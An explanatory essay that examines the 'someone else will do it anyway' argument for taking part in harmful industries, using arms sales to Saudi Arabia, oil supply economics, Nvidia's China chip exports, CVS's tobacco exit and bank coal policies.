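# The "someone else will do it anyway" argument for taking part in harmful industries

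## What does the argument claim?

The replaceability argument is the claim that taking part in something harmful is acceptable because someone else would do it if you did not. Ministers have used it to defend arms exports, employees use it to defend jobs that trouble them, and some companies building advanced AI now use it to defend their work. The argument combines a prediction that other people would step in with a moral claim that their readiness to do so makes taking part acceptable. These two claims need different kinds of support, and a person can accept one but reject the other.

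Boris Johnson, then Britain's Foreign Secretary, used the argument in the House of Commons on 26 October 2016. A Saudi-led coalition had been fighting in Yemen since March 2015, partly with British-made aircraft and bombs. Britain had licensed over £3.3 billion of arms for Saudi Arabia since the bombing began, according to the Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT) statement *Foreign Secretary is putting arms exports to Saudi Arabia ahead of human rights*. A motion from the Labour opposition called on the government to suspend its support for the coalition while investigators looked into alleged war crimes. Johnson replied, according to Hansard (2016), the official record of Parliament, that Britain would be "vacating a space that would rapidly be filled by other western countries". He said those countries would sell with "nothing like the same compunctions, criteria or respect for humanitarian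 law". He considered it more important that Britain would lose its moderating influence over the war. The motion failed by 283 votes to 193, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Opposition Motion* (2016).

Andrew Fastow also thought that someone else would have done what he did, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that this did not excuse him. As finance chief of the American energy company Enron from 1998 to 2001, he played a central part in hiding its losses before it went bankrupt, and he went to prison for it. *A Harvard Professor Studied Infamous White-Collar Criminals. Here's What He Learned* (Parloff, 2016) reports that he was one of nearly 50 prominent white-collar criminals whom the Harvard Business School professor Eugene Soltes got to know. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes a statement by Fastow that Soltes had published. If he had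 refused to go on at any point in his career, Fastow said, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". He compared the excuse to defending a murder by saying that someone else would have committed it.

At least one of Johnson's critics took Fastow's line. The day after the debate, Al-Bab (2016), a website on Arab affairs, replied that Britain had to comply with the law even if less scrupulous countries might make the sales. This reply does not dispute Johnson's forecast. Johnson had told the House that the most relevant test for an export licence was whether there was a clear risk that the weapons would be used in a serious violation of humanitarian law. As he described it, the test concerns what Saudi Arabia might do with British weapons, not what France or the United States might sell instead.

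### Three versions

Johnson packed three separate claims into two sentences, and they are easier to judge apart.

According to the no-difference version of the argument, my taking part changes nothing because someone else would do the same if I didn't. Tony Blair came close to this version in July 2002, when he said that if Britain stopped its defence industry from operating, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". *If I don’t do it somebody else will*, a Butterflies and Wheels column attacking the argument, opens with that quotation.

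The lesser-harm version is that I do less harm than my replacement would. Johnson's remark about compunctions is one example. The philosopher Henry West discusses another in his commentary on "What Job You Can Accept", a teaching case about Gerald, who is considering a job in the pesticide industry. The argument is that if Gerald takes the job and does it badly, the results might be better than if a keener person took it and discovered deadlier or cheaper pesticides.

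In the influence version, I must take part to change how the industry, or its customer, behaves. Johnson's last point was of this kind, and another MP offered some evidence for it. He had visited the air operations centre in Riyadh, where British air force personnel were helping the Saudis with target planning. He believed the assurances he heard there that they were doing all they could to spare civilians. The Scottish National Party's speaker cited the British presence in Saudi command rooms, along with the arms sales, as evidence that Britain had a material stake in the war and therefore a responsibility to the people of Yemen. So the activity that gives a participant influence may also deepen its involvement in the harm.

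The lesser-harm and influence versions are the only ones in which taking part benefits anyone but the participant. If the no-difference version is true, the people of Yemen are as badly off whether or not Britain sells arms, which at most removes a reason against selling. A reason to sell has to come from elsewhere, such as profit, wages, or avoiding the "huge economic damage" that Johnson said a suspension would bring. Someone who says that they do less harm than a rival would, or that they restrain the industry from within, is making a stronger claim. If it is true, the victims are better off because that person takes part, and that could be a reason to take a job one would rather refuse.

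The stronger claims also need more evidence. To show lesser harm, a seller has to compare its conduct with that of a rival who has not yet made the sale. To show influence, it has to establish that it has influence and uses it, that the customer responds, and that the resulting good outweighs any harm its participation adds. Falk and his colleagues describe Johnson's speech as a refined form of the argument because it includes claims of good side effects, and they warn that such side effects may often be mere excuses.

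The versions are also hard to combine. The no-difference version works best when the replacement is just like the participant, while the lesser-harm version requires the replacement to be worse. The claim that taking part brings influence is even harder to reconcile with easy replacement. If Saudi Arabia could quickly buy the same arms elsewhere, a British threat to stop selling would give it little reason to change its conduct. Johnson could answer that British influence came from long diplomatic ties and military advice, which another arms seller could not quickly supply. That may be right, but then the forecast that others would take Britain's place is true only of the arms themselves.

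### The premises

Written out in full, the no-difference version runs:

1. If I did not do it, someone else would.
2. They would do as much of it as I do, and as soon.
3. They would do at least as much harm in doing it.
4. An act that leaves nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been is not wrong.

It follows that my taking part is not wrong. Premises 1 to 3 are factual and premise 4 is moral.

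All the factual premises concern what would have happened if a person or firm had acted differently. Nobody can observe how the war in Yemen would have gone if Britain had stopped selling arms in 2016. Anyone who asserts these premises is estimating, perhaps from the spare capacity of rival manufacturers or from what happened when an earlier seller left. The person making the estimate often has a financial interest in the answer. The Butterflies and Wheels column points out that we mostly hear the argument from people who would lose something by abstaining. Their interest is a good reason to check the estimate, though it doesn't make it false.

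The prediction that someone else will do it anyway can fail in several ways. If there is a 90% chance that someone else will step in, refusing still has a 10% chance of preventing the harm, which matters a lot when the harm is great. A rival might also fill only half an order, which spares some people, or need another year to deliver, which delays the harm to others. And the replacement may be more careful, in which case taking the job makes things worse than refusing it.

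The factual premises also don't establish that the act leaves nobody worse off, which the moral premise requires. Suppose that if I didn't sell bombs, a rival would sell the same number on the same day, and those bombs would kill the same number of people. If they would kill different people, my sale doesn't raise the death toll, but it still leaves somebody dead who would have lived. A defender of the argument must therefore either show that the same people would have suffered anyway or replace the moral premise with a stronger one, that an act is not wrong so long as it adds nothing to the total harm. Many people who would accept the original premise would hesitate over the stronger one.

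The other versions change this list. The lesser-harm version requires the replacement to be worse overall, which can be true even if the replacement does less of the work. For example, a rival that sold half as many bombs to a customer who used each one three times as destructively would do one and a half times the harm. The influence version adds a factual premise, that taking part gives someone power to reduce harm that they would not have from outside.

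The Butterflies and Wheels column argues that even consequentialism, the family of theories on which the rightness of an act depends on its results, cannot support the moral premise, because an act with a bad consequence is wrong even if others are willing to do it. This is too quick, because consequentialists usually compare what happens if a person acts with what happens if they don't, and if the two outcomes are equally bad, they have no obvious reason to object. Taliaferro (2017), a philosopher answering a reader's question, says that if an injury really is inevitable, a utilitarian may treat it as an open question who should cause it.

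The column's better argument does not depend on consequentialism. In its example, a group of young men come across an old person alone. One of them is determined that somebody in the group will rob the person, and nobody can dissuade him. If one of his companions then does the mugging, hardly anyone would call the companion blameless, even though the robbery would have happened anyway. The factual premises may well be true in this case, so anyone who blames the companion must be rejecting the moral premise. Philosophers have disputed whether rejecting it is the right response since at least 1975, when Jonathan Glover published an essay on the problem.

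### Replaceable and pivotal

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers, uses the idea of replaceability to separate a person's direct effect from the difference they make. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations directly saves 100 lives. If she had turned the post down, though, another surgeon would probably have taken it and saved many of the same patients. Her counterfactual impact is only the difference between her 100 and the number the other surgeon would have saved. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, repeats the example and defines a person as more replaceable the less the effects of the role would change if the next most likely candidate filled it.

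The same subtraction of what a replacement would have done works for harm, and anyone who uses it to reduce their blame should be ready to apply it to their achievements too. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours cautioned against assuming that a replaceable person has little effect, and said that a confident claim about this needs a detailed analysis of the particular job. It suggested, among other things, asking the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you.

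A person is pivotal when their choice decides whether the outcome happens. Falk and his colleagues, who have tested the replacement excuse in experiments, use the firing squad as an example of people who are not pivotal. One accurate shot is enough to kill, so each member can reason that the prisoner will die whether or not he fires. Similarly, a citizen who wants an illegal permit needs only one corrupt official, so an honest official who expects a colleague to take the bribe may conclude that refusing it would achieve nothing.

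Whether someone counts as pivotal depends on whether we include the people who could replace them. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) use an example from the film *Ocean's 8*, in which a gang recruits a gifted computer hacker and a pickpocket for a robbery. They call both women pivotal because the robbery would have failed if either role had gone unfilled. But the gang could easily have found another pickpocket, while hackers that skilled were rare. Only the hacker is pivotal once we count substitutes, as the replaceability argument requires.

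The hacker also illustrates a capability gap, which is the difference between what a participant can do and what its most likely replacement could do, or the delay before the replacement could do the same. Crispin Blunt, who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, described such a gap in the Yemen debate. He told the House that if the Saudis had to turn elsewhere, they would not get laser-guided bombs and would lose British advice. Blunt and Johnson both opposed the motion, but Blunt's forecast fits poorly with Johnson's claim that others would rapidly fill the space. Cruder bombs might kill more civilians per strike, but a less capable air force might also carry out fewer strikes, so Blunt's claim supports continued sales only if the first effect is larger.

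### "Too small to matter" is a different claim

Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 essay, distinguishes the replaceability argument from the claim that one's own contribution is too small to matter. People often conflate the two. A scientist who joins a chemical weapons programme because another scientist would otherwise take the post is using the replaceability argument. A person who gives nothing to famine relief because any gift would be too small to make a difference is making the second claim, which doesn't depend on whether another donor would give the money instead.

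The reply to the famine argument is that a gift shouldn't be judged by whether it ends the famine. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover, calls judging it that way a "size illusion": a gift can do very little to reduce a famine and still save someone's life. This reply doesn't answer the scientist, who can agree that the research is important and that one chemist contributes a lot to it. Evidence that the post would otherwise stay empty, or that the next candidate would be slower or less able, would count against the scientist's argument.

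The size of a contribution and how easily it could be replaced can vary independently. If a manufacturer supplies half the bombs in a war, rivals with idle factories and the same designs may replace all of its supply. A technician might spend only an afternoon fixing a fault, but if nobody else understands it, the aircraft can't fly without that work. Votes of equal size can also differ in whether they could have changed the outcome. Wu and Gerstenberg compare a committee that passes one policy by ten votes to one with a committee that passes another by six to five. Any member of the majority could have changed the second result by switching sides, but not the first.

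The two claims also depend on other people in different ways. The philosopher Kagan (2011) describes cases in which many acts together do harm although no single act seems to make a difference, whether or not other people are doing the same. These cases don't require anyone to be waiting to step in, but the replaceability argument works only if somebody else is willing and able to do the work, so the last qualified chemist prepared to do the research can no longer use it, however small the task.

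## When a seller withdraws, how much of the harm do competitors bring back?

In most markets, rivals would replace only part of the output of a seller who leaves. They already produce as much as is profitable at the current price, so they would produce more only if the price rose, and a higher price would make some customers buy less. The replacement share, R, is the fraction of the withdrawn seller's output that other sellers make up. The no-difference version of the argument depends on R being 1, meaning that rivals replace all of it.

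Withdrawal here means the output stops. Selling a coal mine to another firm is not withdrawal, because the coal still reaches the market.

### From a higher price to a replacement share

The calculation uses three numbers. The rivals' supply elasticity, eS, is the percentage by which they raise output when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity, eD, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases after the same rise, written here without its usual minus sign. The third number, s, is the rivals' market share before the withdrawal.

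Suppose buyers purchase 10,000 units a year and a firm that sells 100 of them closes. At the old price, buyers now want 100 more units than the remaining firms offer, so they bid the price up. If eS is 0.6 and eD is 0.4, a 1% price rise leads rivals to sell about 60 more units and buyers to purchase 40 fewer. That closes the gap, so the price stops rising. Rivals have replaced 60 of the 100 withdrawn units, so R is 0.6.

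The general version works the same way. If the price rises by x per cent, rivals add s × eS × x per cent of the market's original volume, and buyers give up eD × x per cent of it. These two amounts must add up to the withdrawn output. Dividing the rivals' part by the total gives the replacement share, and x cancels because it appears in every term:

R = s·eS / (eD + s·eS)

For a small seller, s is close to 1 and hardly affects R. If the firm had supplied half the market, s would be 0.5 and R would drop to about 0.43, since the rivals would be expanding from a smaller base. This figure is rough because losing half the supply would raise the price by far more than 1%, and elasticities measured for small changes may not hold for large ones.

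Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derive the same relation for oil, where economists call the replacement share "market leakage". They average all producers' supply elasticities, weighted by share of world output. A producer that would not change its output at the current price counts as zero in that average. A seller that has left the market also counts as zero, which is why s appears in the formula.

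Under the formula, replacement is full (R equals 1) only if buyers purchase the same quantity at any price (eD is 0), or if rivals will supply any quantity without a rise in price (eS is infinite). Supporters of oil drilling in the United States have claimed full replacement, calling it "perfect substitution", but Prest and colleagues reject both conditions for oil. Drivers can travel less or switch to electric cars, and if the supply of oil were infinitely elastic, its price would never move when demand or supply changed.

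In other markets, competitors may replace more of the lost supply than they do in oil. A government at war might buy the same number of bombs at any price it is likely to face, and a factory running at half capacity might fill a second order as cheaply as the first. So the economics of oil doesn't refute Boris Johnson's forecast that other countries would rapidly take Britain's place in Saudi Arabia. Refuting it would require evidence about rival arms manufacturers and how much the Saudis were prepared to pay.

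All this assumes that the seller would otherwise have stayed in business. Prest and colleagues point out that closing an oil well that has stopped making money achieves nothing, because its owner would have closed it anyway.

### When the replacement does more harm

R measures units of output, while the lesser-harm version of the argument is about harm. To compare the two, we need the relative harm, k, which is the replacement's harm per unit divided by that of the seller who withdrew.

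Suppose a seller withdraws 100 units that each do one unit of harm, and rivals replace a fraction R of them with units that each do k units of harm. If R is 0.6, rivals sell 60 more units, which do 60 × k units of harm. If k is 1.5, that is 90 units of harm, so total harm falls by 10. If k is 2, it is 120, so total harm rises by 20. In general, withdrawal lowers total harm only when R × k is below 1.

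By the same test, a defence like Johnson's begins to work when staying in the market does less harm than leaving it. If R is 0.6, rivals must do more than 1.67 times as much harm per unit as the seller for this to be true, and if R is 0.9, more than 1.11 times as much. So a seller needs to show how much worse its competitors are.

The result also depends on which rivals expand. The relevant harm comes from the extra units they produce because of the withdrawal, which can be more or less harmful than their usual output. The next barrel of oil, for example, often comes from a field that takes more energy to exploit, so Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2014), in *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*, set the emissions from extracting an additional barrel 50% above the available averages.

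The test also leaves out what happens to the buyers of the 40 units that nobody replaced. Suppose half of them switch to another product that does half as much harm. That adds 10 units of harm, which cancels the whole gain in the example with k at 1.5. Prest and colleagues allow for this effect but expect it to be small for oil, because oil has had few substitutes in transport and electric cars cause only about a quarter to a third of the emissions per mile of conventional cars. The effect can matter more for natural gas. Fæhn and colleagues left Norwegian gas out of their calculations because some buyers who lost it might burn coal, and they could not tell whether global emissions would go up or down.

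### What keeps rivals from filling the gap

Anything that stops rivals from expanding makes eS small. Licensing can block them completely. If a government authorises only two firms to make a controlled product, a third cannot start making it when the price rises. A patent has a similar effect until it expires, though a competitor may still be able to sell a different product that does much the same job.

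A shortage of skilled workers is a less absolute barrier. An employer can hire specialists away from another by paying more, but that leaves their old employer short, and training new ones takes years. Capital is a barrier mainly because a firm that needs a new mine or factory must persuade investors that the higher price will last beyond construction. A rival whose plant already runs day and night can't fill even a small extra order until it has built more capacity.

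Having few rivals usually lowers R too, but less reliably. A handful of large producers might prefer to take the higher price without selling more. Fæhn and colleagues tried several assumptions about OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. If OPEC kept its output fixed when Norway cut extraction, the net reduction in global emissions would be 49% of the gross cut, compared with 35% in their main case, where OPEC set its output to maximise its income. But an income-maximising OPEC replaced slightly more Norwegian oil than a competitive one would have. And if OPEC chose to defend a fixed oil price, it would replace all of the lost oil, leaving no climate benefit. This is a more realistic way for full replacement to happen than a flat supply curve, since it requires only a large producer that has spare capacity and wants to maintain a particular price.

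A seller can sometimes lower R itself. Fæhn and colleagues show that if Norway cut its oil consumption by as much as its production, the world price would not change and foreign producers would have no reason to pump more. *Partners, Not Rivals* (Prest 2022) examines policies that combine the two kinds of cut for this purpose. A group of countries could also buy the foreign deposits that would be next in line for extraction and leave them in the ground. Fæhn and colleagues credit this idea to the economist Bård Harstad but doubt that it would be easy in practice, because the parties would have different information and negotiations might fail.

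### Months, years and inventions

Competitors can replace more of the lost supply when they have more time. Within the first year, extra oil can come only from stocks, output that producers had been holding back for political reasons, shale wells and further drilling in existing fields. New conventional fields take several years. *What is the effect of EU's fuel-tax cuts on Russia's oil income?* (2022) therefore sets the supply elasticity at zero for the first six months. It cites six studies that put the elasticity between 0 and 0.27 within a year, and uses 0.13 for the long run.

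If eS is zero, so is R, and for a while nobody replaces the lost output. Some replacement seems to begin within months. *Not All Oil Price Shocks Are Alike* (2024), which repeats an influential 2009 analysis by the economist Lutz Kilian, found that world oil output partly recovered within five months of an unexpected disruption. Kilian attributed the recovery to other regions, which tend to produce more when one region's output is cut. World totals alone can't prove this, since the disrupted producers may also have been repairing their own wells.

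R does not always climb towards 1, because buyers also need time to respond. People don't replace a car or a boiler in the week that fuel gets more expensive. If both elasticities double, R stays the same, though the price still jumps after a sudden withdrawal and eases as both sides adjust.

The period that matters depends on the harm. If a seller refuses to supply bombs for a six-month offensive, the people who would have died in it benefit even if a rival fills the whole order a year later. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that a barrel burned next year does nearly the same damage as one burned today, so climate studies rely on long-run elasticities.

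In the economist Harold Hotelling's 1931 theory of mining, owners of a limited resource eventually extract all of it and choose only when. If one seller withdraws, the higher price may make rivals extract sooner, but it can't make them extract more in total, so they replace none of the lost supply in the long run. Prest and colleagues discuss this case but set it aside, because the theory has weak empirical support and because cheap clean energy would leave some oil in the ground.

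For an invention, the capability gap is mostly the delay before someone else makes it, so the effect of abstaining has to be measured in time. Suppose an invention would do 10 units of harm a year, and the next person able to make it is three years behind. An inventor who refuses prevents 30 units of harm, and the delay may also give other people time to prepare. A calculation in units of output would put the benefit of abstaining at zero, because the long-run replacement share is 1 if someone else would eventually make the same discovery.

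That delay can be underestimated once the inventor's product is on sale, because competitors then know that it can be made and can often take it apart and copy it. A rival that is six months behind the inventor today might have been years behind without an example to follow, so the current gap may be shorter than the delay the inventor would have caused by refusing at the start.

### Estimates for oil

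Economists have studied replacement closely in the oil market, though they can't observe it directly. If a well in New Mexico closes and a producer on another continent pumps more oil as a result, no record connects the two. Economists therefore estimate replacement with models, and the accuracy of their estimates depends on the elasticities they use.

Norway produces around 2% of the world's oil. Fæhn and colleagues modelled what would happen if it produced slightly less, using long-run elasticities of 0.5 for both demand and non-OPEC supply. Other oil producers made up 51% of the cut if OPEC behaved competitively and 55% if it maximised its income. Some customers also switched to coal and gas, which cancelled about another 9% of the gross saving in emissions. After small adjustments for emissions from extraction, global emissions fell by 0.35 to 0.38 tonnes for each tonne of carbon dioxide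 in the oil that Norway left unextracted.

Their figures also bear on the defence that Norwegian oil does less harm because it is cleaner to produce. They estimate that extracting a thousand tonnes of it causes about 90 tonnes of emissions, against 300 for other producers outside OPEC. But burning that much oil releases about 3,070 tonnes wherever it came from, so k is only about 1.07 over the oil's whole life. With R at 0.55, k would have to exceed 1.8 before cutting Norwegian production raised emissions.

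Prest and colleagues took their elasticities from a review of earlier studies. The average was 0.42 for supply, from nine estimates, and 0.33 in size for demand, from 21. They drew values at random from both lists thousands of times and got an average R of 57%. Combining these draws with emissions data for 586 oil and gas fields, they found that removing a barrel of average oil, which causes 520 kilograms of emissions, cut emissions by 220 kilograms, with a 95% range from 30 to 450. For a barrel from the Canadian oil sands, which causes about 650 kilograms, the reduction was larger, at 350 kilograms, because the average replacement oil is cleaner (k is about 0.8).

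Prest and colleagues ran 1.53 million simulations, and emissions fell in 98.68% of them. This strongly supports the view that R × k is below 1 for oil, but the percentage isn't the probability that the view is true, because it depends on which supply and demand estimates they included. They excluded three demand estimates as implausible, and two of those, 0.04 and 0.05, would have put R at about 0.9 if combined with the average supply elasticity. They used only nine supply estimates, at least three of which share an author. Even if R were 0.9, though, emissions would still fall unless the replacement oil were over 11% dirtier than the oil withdrawn.

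The proposed Keystone XL pipeline from the Canadian oil sands raised the reverse question, because it would add supply. Extra oil lowers the price, so other producers cut back and consumers burn more. Lazarus and Erickson (2014) estimated the effect with a simple supply-and-demand model in *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets*. According to Scientific American's *Keystone XL Would Increase Greenhouse Gas Pollution*, they found that each additional barrel from the oil sands would raise world consumption by 0.6 barrels. That implies other producers would cut back by about 0.4 barrels. On that estimate, the pipeline could add up to 110 million tonnes of emissions a year, four times the US State Department's upper estimate of 27 million.

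The lower end of their range was zero because the State Department had concluded that the pipeline would not affect how much oil the Canadians produced. If trains would carry the same oil anyway, the replacement happens in transport rather than through rival producers selling more oil. In a reply to their critics, *A critique of our Keystone paper is probably not precisely correct, either* (2014), Lazarus and Erickson called this outcome unlikely, along with the opposite extreme, in which production would rise by the pipeline's full 830,000 barrels a day.

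One of those critics, Michael Levi, had found a real weakness in Lazarus and Erickson's supply elasticity of 0.13, which assumed an oil price of about $101 a barrel in 2020. But the State Department's analysis suggested that the pipeline would matter most for oil sands production at $65 to $75. They accepted that the supply elasticity would be about 0.85 at those prices. The formula then gives an R of about 0.8 instead of 0.4, and their upper estimate of the added emissions halves to 54 million tonnes. So other producers would adjust most at the same prices at which the pipeline would do most to expand the oil sands.

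| Source and case | eS | eD | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazarus and Erickson, oil at about $101 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| Fæhn and colleagues, competitive OPEC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Fæhn and colleagues, income-maximising OPEC | 0.5 (outside OPEC) | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Prest and colleagues, average of simulations | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Lazarus and Erickson, oil at $65 to $75 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.81 |

The Keystone values of R in the table come from the formula, with s set to 1. Much of the disagreement is about supply. The long-run elasticity of 0.13 in the study of Russian oil income is less than a third of the average that Prest and colleagues found, partly because the "long run" in the Russian study can be as short as three years.

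*Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) examined 84 reforms of oil production taxes between 2000 and 2019. Higher taxes mainly reduced oil exploration and discoveries, and in the short term they reduced output only from unconventional sources. This fits the idea that supply responds slowly and largely through new fields. The paper also estimates that raising royalties worldwide by 20 percentage points would cut average annual emissions from oil by 5 to 7% between 2020 and 2100. That figure can't be converted into R for a single seller, because the seller's rivals would pay the higher royalties too.

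None of these figures applies to coal. Power stations can often replace coal with gas or renewable energy, which makes buyers more responsive and lowers R. But coal is plentiful, and R rises if rival mines can expand cheaply. An estimate for a particular mine also has to account for the quality of its coal and who else can ship that grade to the same customers. Courts ruling on new mines have had to decide whether to believe such estimates.

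Withdrawal can be a reasonable choice even when competitors replace much of the lost supply. In the main case that Fæhn and colleagues modelled, other producers replaced over half of the oil Norway withdrew, yet the cheapest way for Norway to cut global emissions by 5 million tonnes was to get about two-thirds of the reduction from producing less oil. Relying only on lower consumption at home would have cost more than twice as much. The result depended on the cost of each tonne of emissions saved after replacement, and some of Norway's ageing fields earned so little that closing them cost almost nothing.

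### Nvidia and the Chinese chipmakers

Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of advanced chips to China on national security grounds. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, argues that the restrictions give the Chinese market to local competitors. In May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, he said that China did not need Nvidia's products and that Huawei, a Chinese rival, was "flourishing in our absence". IBTimes UK's *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake* reports that, in remarks prepared for a congressional interview on 1 December, he warned that a protected home market could help Chinese firms develop competing products and then expand abroad.

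The claim that protection helps Huawei doesn't fit easily with the claim that China already has all the chips it needs. Protection helps Huawei only if Chinese customers would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, presumably because they think Nvidia's chips are better or cheaper. In that case there is a capability gap, and China doesn't yet have all the chips it needs.

Some evidence supports Huang. The Chinese government has pushed companies to use domestic chips and discouraged some purchases from Nvidia, according to IBTimes Australia's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia Exit Could Hand China's AI Chip Market to Huawei*. George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group told CNBC that a full American ban could give Huawei a larger share of the market. Huawei and China Mobile's Hubei branch said in June 2026 that they had tested an AI system running on Huawei's Ascend chips in a live telephone network,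 according to Global Times' *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*. But that test involved running a finished model, so it provides little evidence about whether the same chips could replace Nvidia's for training new models.

A larger market share for Huawei wouldn't be enough to estimate R either. If the United States stopped every sale, Chinese suppliers would by definition have nearly the whole legal market, even if that market had shrunk by half. To estimate R, we would need to divide the computing power that Chinese chipmakers added because of the export limits by the computing power that the limits took away. Counting chips wouldn't work, because it may take several weaker chips to match one better one.

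The reaction to American rules announced on 16 November 2026 suggests that competitors fall far short of fully replacing lost supply. The rules require a licence before data centres outside the United States can provide significant computing power to Chinese clients. Such centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, according to an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the loss of access "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term data-centre plans. Neither company would have had much reason to warn its investors if Huawei could promptly have supplied equivalent chips.

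Chinese customers were also still buying from Nvidia. It shipped $2.4 billion of its older Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter it reported in November, according to Global Times. That was only about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but spending that much suggests the customers still needed the products. On the day of those results, Colette Kress, who was briefly standing in for Huang as chief executive, said Nvidia would stop selling its H200 chip in China.

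The rented data centres, as well as Chinese chipmakers, helped fill the gap left by the earlier restrictions. After 2022, Chinese firms turned increasingly to computing power abroad, and at least some of it ran on Nvidia's own chips. One loan that bankers put on hold in November was to pay for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian centre serving ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. So part of what looked like competitors replacing Nvidia was Nvidia's chips reaching the same customers through data centres abroad.

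Export limits also differ from a decision by Nvidia alone to stop selling, because they apply to other American chipmakers too, including some of the rivals best able to replace it. R should therefore be lower under the limits than if Nvidia withdrew by itself.

Most of this evidence covers the near term, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the answer. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and Chinese companies have reason to complain about rules that raise their costs. Huang may have a better case over a longer period. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times expect a significant near-term setback for Chinese AI, but the newspaper also reports that the rules have turned home-grown chips from a back-up plan into a priority. If that effort succeeds, the limits will have achieved a delay, and Huawei may end up stronger than if Nvidia had kept its customers.

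## What happened when companies withdrew?

After a company withdraws, researchers can see what its customers do next. But sales of cigarettes and coal change for many reasons, so researchers need a comparison group that the withdrawal affected less. They also have to check the company's competitors, so that they don't mistake customers switching suppliers for a fall in harm.

### Cigarettes at CVS

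CVS, one of the largest pharmacy chains in the United States, stopped selling tobacco in its 7,800 stores in September 2014. It gave up about $2 billion in sales a year, according to Fortune (2015). Market theory suggests that rivals would replace nearly all of these sales, because a petrol station can order more cigarettes without raising its price. Total tobacco sales could still fall if some smokers didn't bother to go elsewhere, or if they responded to the anti-smoking campaign that CVS launched at the same time.

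Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of CVS Pharmacy’s Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, used records from households that scan everything they buy, at any shop. The records therefore still included the purchases of smokers who switched from CVS to a petrol station. They sorted 8,952 households by where they had bought cigarettes in the three months before CVS stopped selling them, and followed them for up to a year. They counted a household as having stopped buying cigarettes if it bought none for six months.

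| Where the household had bought cigarettes | Households | Median packs in three months | Stopped buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at CVS | 185 | 4 | 31% |
| At CVS and elsewhere | 453 | 26 | 11% |
| Only elsewhere | 8,314 | 10 | 19% |

After adjusting for income, age, earlier purchases and other differences, Polinski and colleagues found that households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38% more likely to stop buying them than households that had never bought them there (95% confidence interval 6% to 81%). Households that had used both CVS and other shops were no more likely to stop. They were heavier smokers and already knew where else to buy cigarettes.

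Most of the CVS-only households had bought cigarettes in just one of the three months, and someone who smokes that rarely might go half a year without buying a pack. So Polinski and colleagues also looked at the previous year, when CVS still sold tobacco. Over six months in 2013, 17% of CVS-only households stopped buying cigarettes, compared with 27% in 2014. Among other households, 12% stopped in both years. This makes a real effect more likely, but the comparison depends on 20 CVS-only households that stopped in the first year and 25 in the second.

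The state figures cover far more people. Polinski and colleagues compared cigarette purchases at all kinds of shops in 13 states where CVS had a market share of at least 15% with those in three states where it had no stores. Purchases in the CVS states showed no significant change at first, then fell steadily relative to the others, by an extra 0.14 packs per smoker each month. The estimated reduction over eight months was about 5.3 packs per smoker, or 95 million packs, which was 1% of sales in those states.

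This total leaves out the initial change because it wasn't statistically significant. The estimated change was a rise of 0.52 packs per smoker per month, which over eight months would cancel about 4.2 of the 5.3 packs. If a pack cost about $6, CVS had been selling roughly 220 million packs every eight months. A fall of 95 million would put the replacement share, R, at about 0.6, while including the initial rise would put it at about 0.9. Both figures are too high if CVS made many of its sales outside the 13 states, and too low if the anti-smoking campaign caused part of the fall.

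CVS paid for the study and helped to design and interpret it, and all six authors worked there at the time. I put more weight on the finding that some occasional smokers stopped than on the figure of 95 million packs. The state data also end after eight months. In 2017, CVS was still the only one of the five largest pharmacy chains not selling tobacco, according to *The Impact of the CVS Removal of Tobacco Products on Cigarette Consumption*.

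A cigarette does the same damage whoever sells it, so the relative harm, k, should be close to 1. It might be a little lower, because smokers trying to quit buy nicotine patches at pharmacies, where cigarettes on sale could tempt them.

### Bank loans to coal companies

In 2020 the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian mining company, said its banking relationships were strong. By 2023 he was saying it was "increasingly difficult being a coal producer to attract external funding". *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) quotes both remarks and identifies 82 banks that announced limits on financing coal between 2014 and 2021. Many economists expected such limits to achieve little, because coal companies could borrow from other banks instead.

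The limits varied widely. MUFG, a Japanese bank, ruled out little more than new coal power stations and mines that remove mountaintops. Barclays also planned to phase out general loans to companies that earn much of their revenue from coal. Green and Vallee scored each policy by the share of possible coal financing it banned, giving MUFG 0.14 and Barclays 0.93.

They also found that, among banks dealing with the same coal company in the same year, those with strict policies provided less money. A company that wanted to borrow less would have no obvious reason to cut back mainly with the strict banks. This suggests that the strict banks had reduced their supply of loans.

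To find out whether other lenders filled the gap, Green and Vallee looked at total borrowing by companies that had relied to different degrees on banks that later adopted strict coal policies. They measured this reliance using lending relationships from 2009 to 2013, before the policies existed, and compared companies of similar size and companies in the same country. A company whose reliance on these banks was one standard deviation higher borrowed about 20% less per year. It didn't make up the difference by issuing shares, and Green and Vallee detected no increase in borrowing from banks without coal policies.

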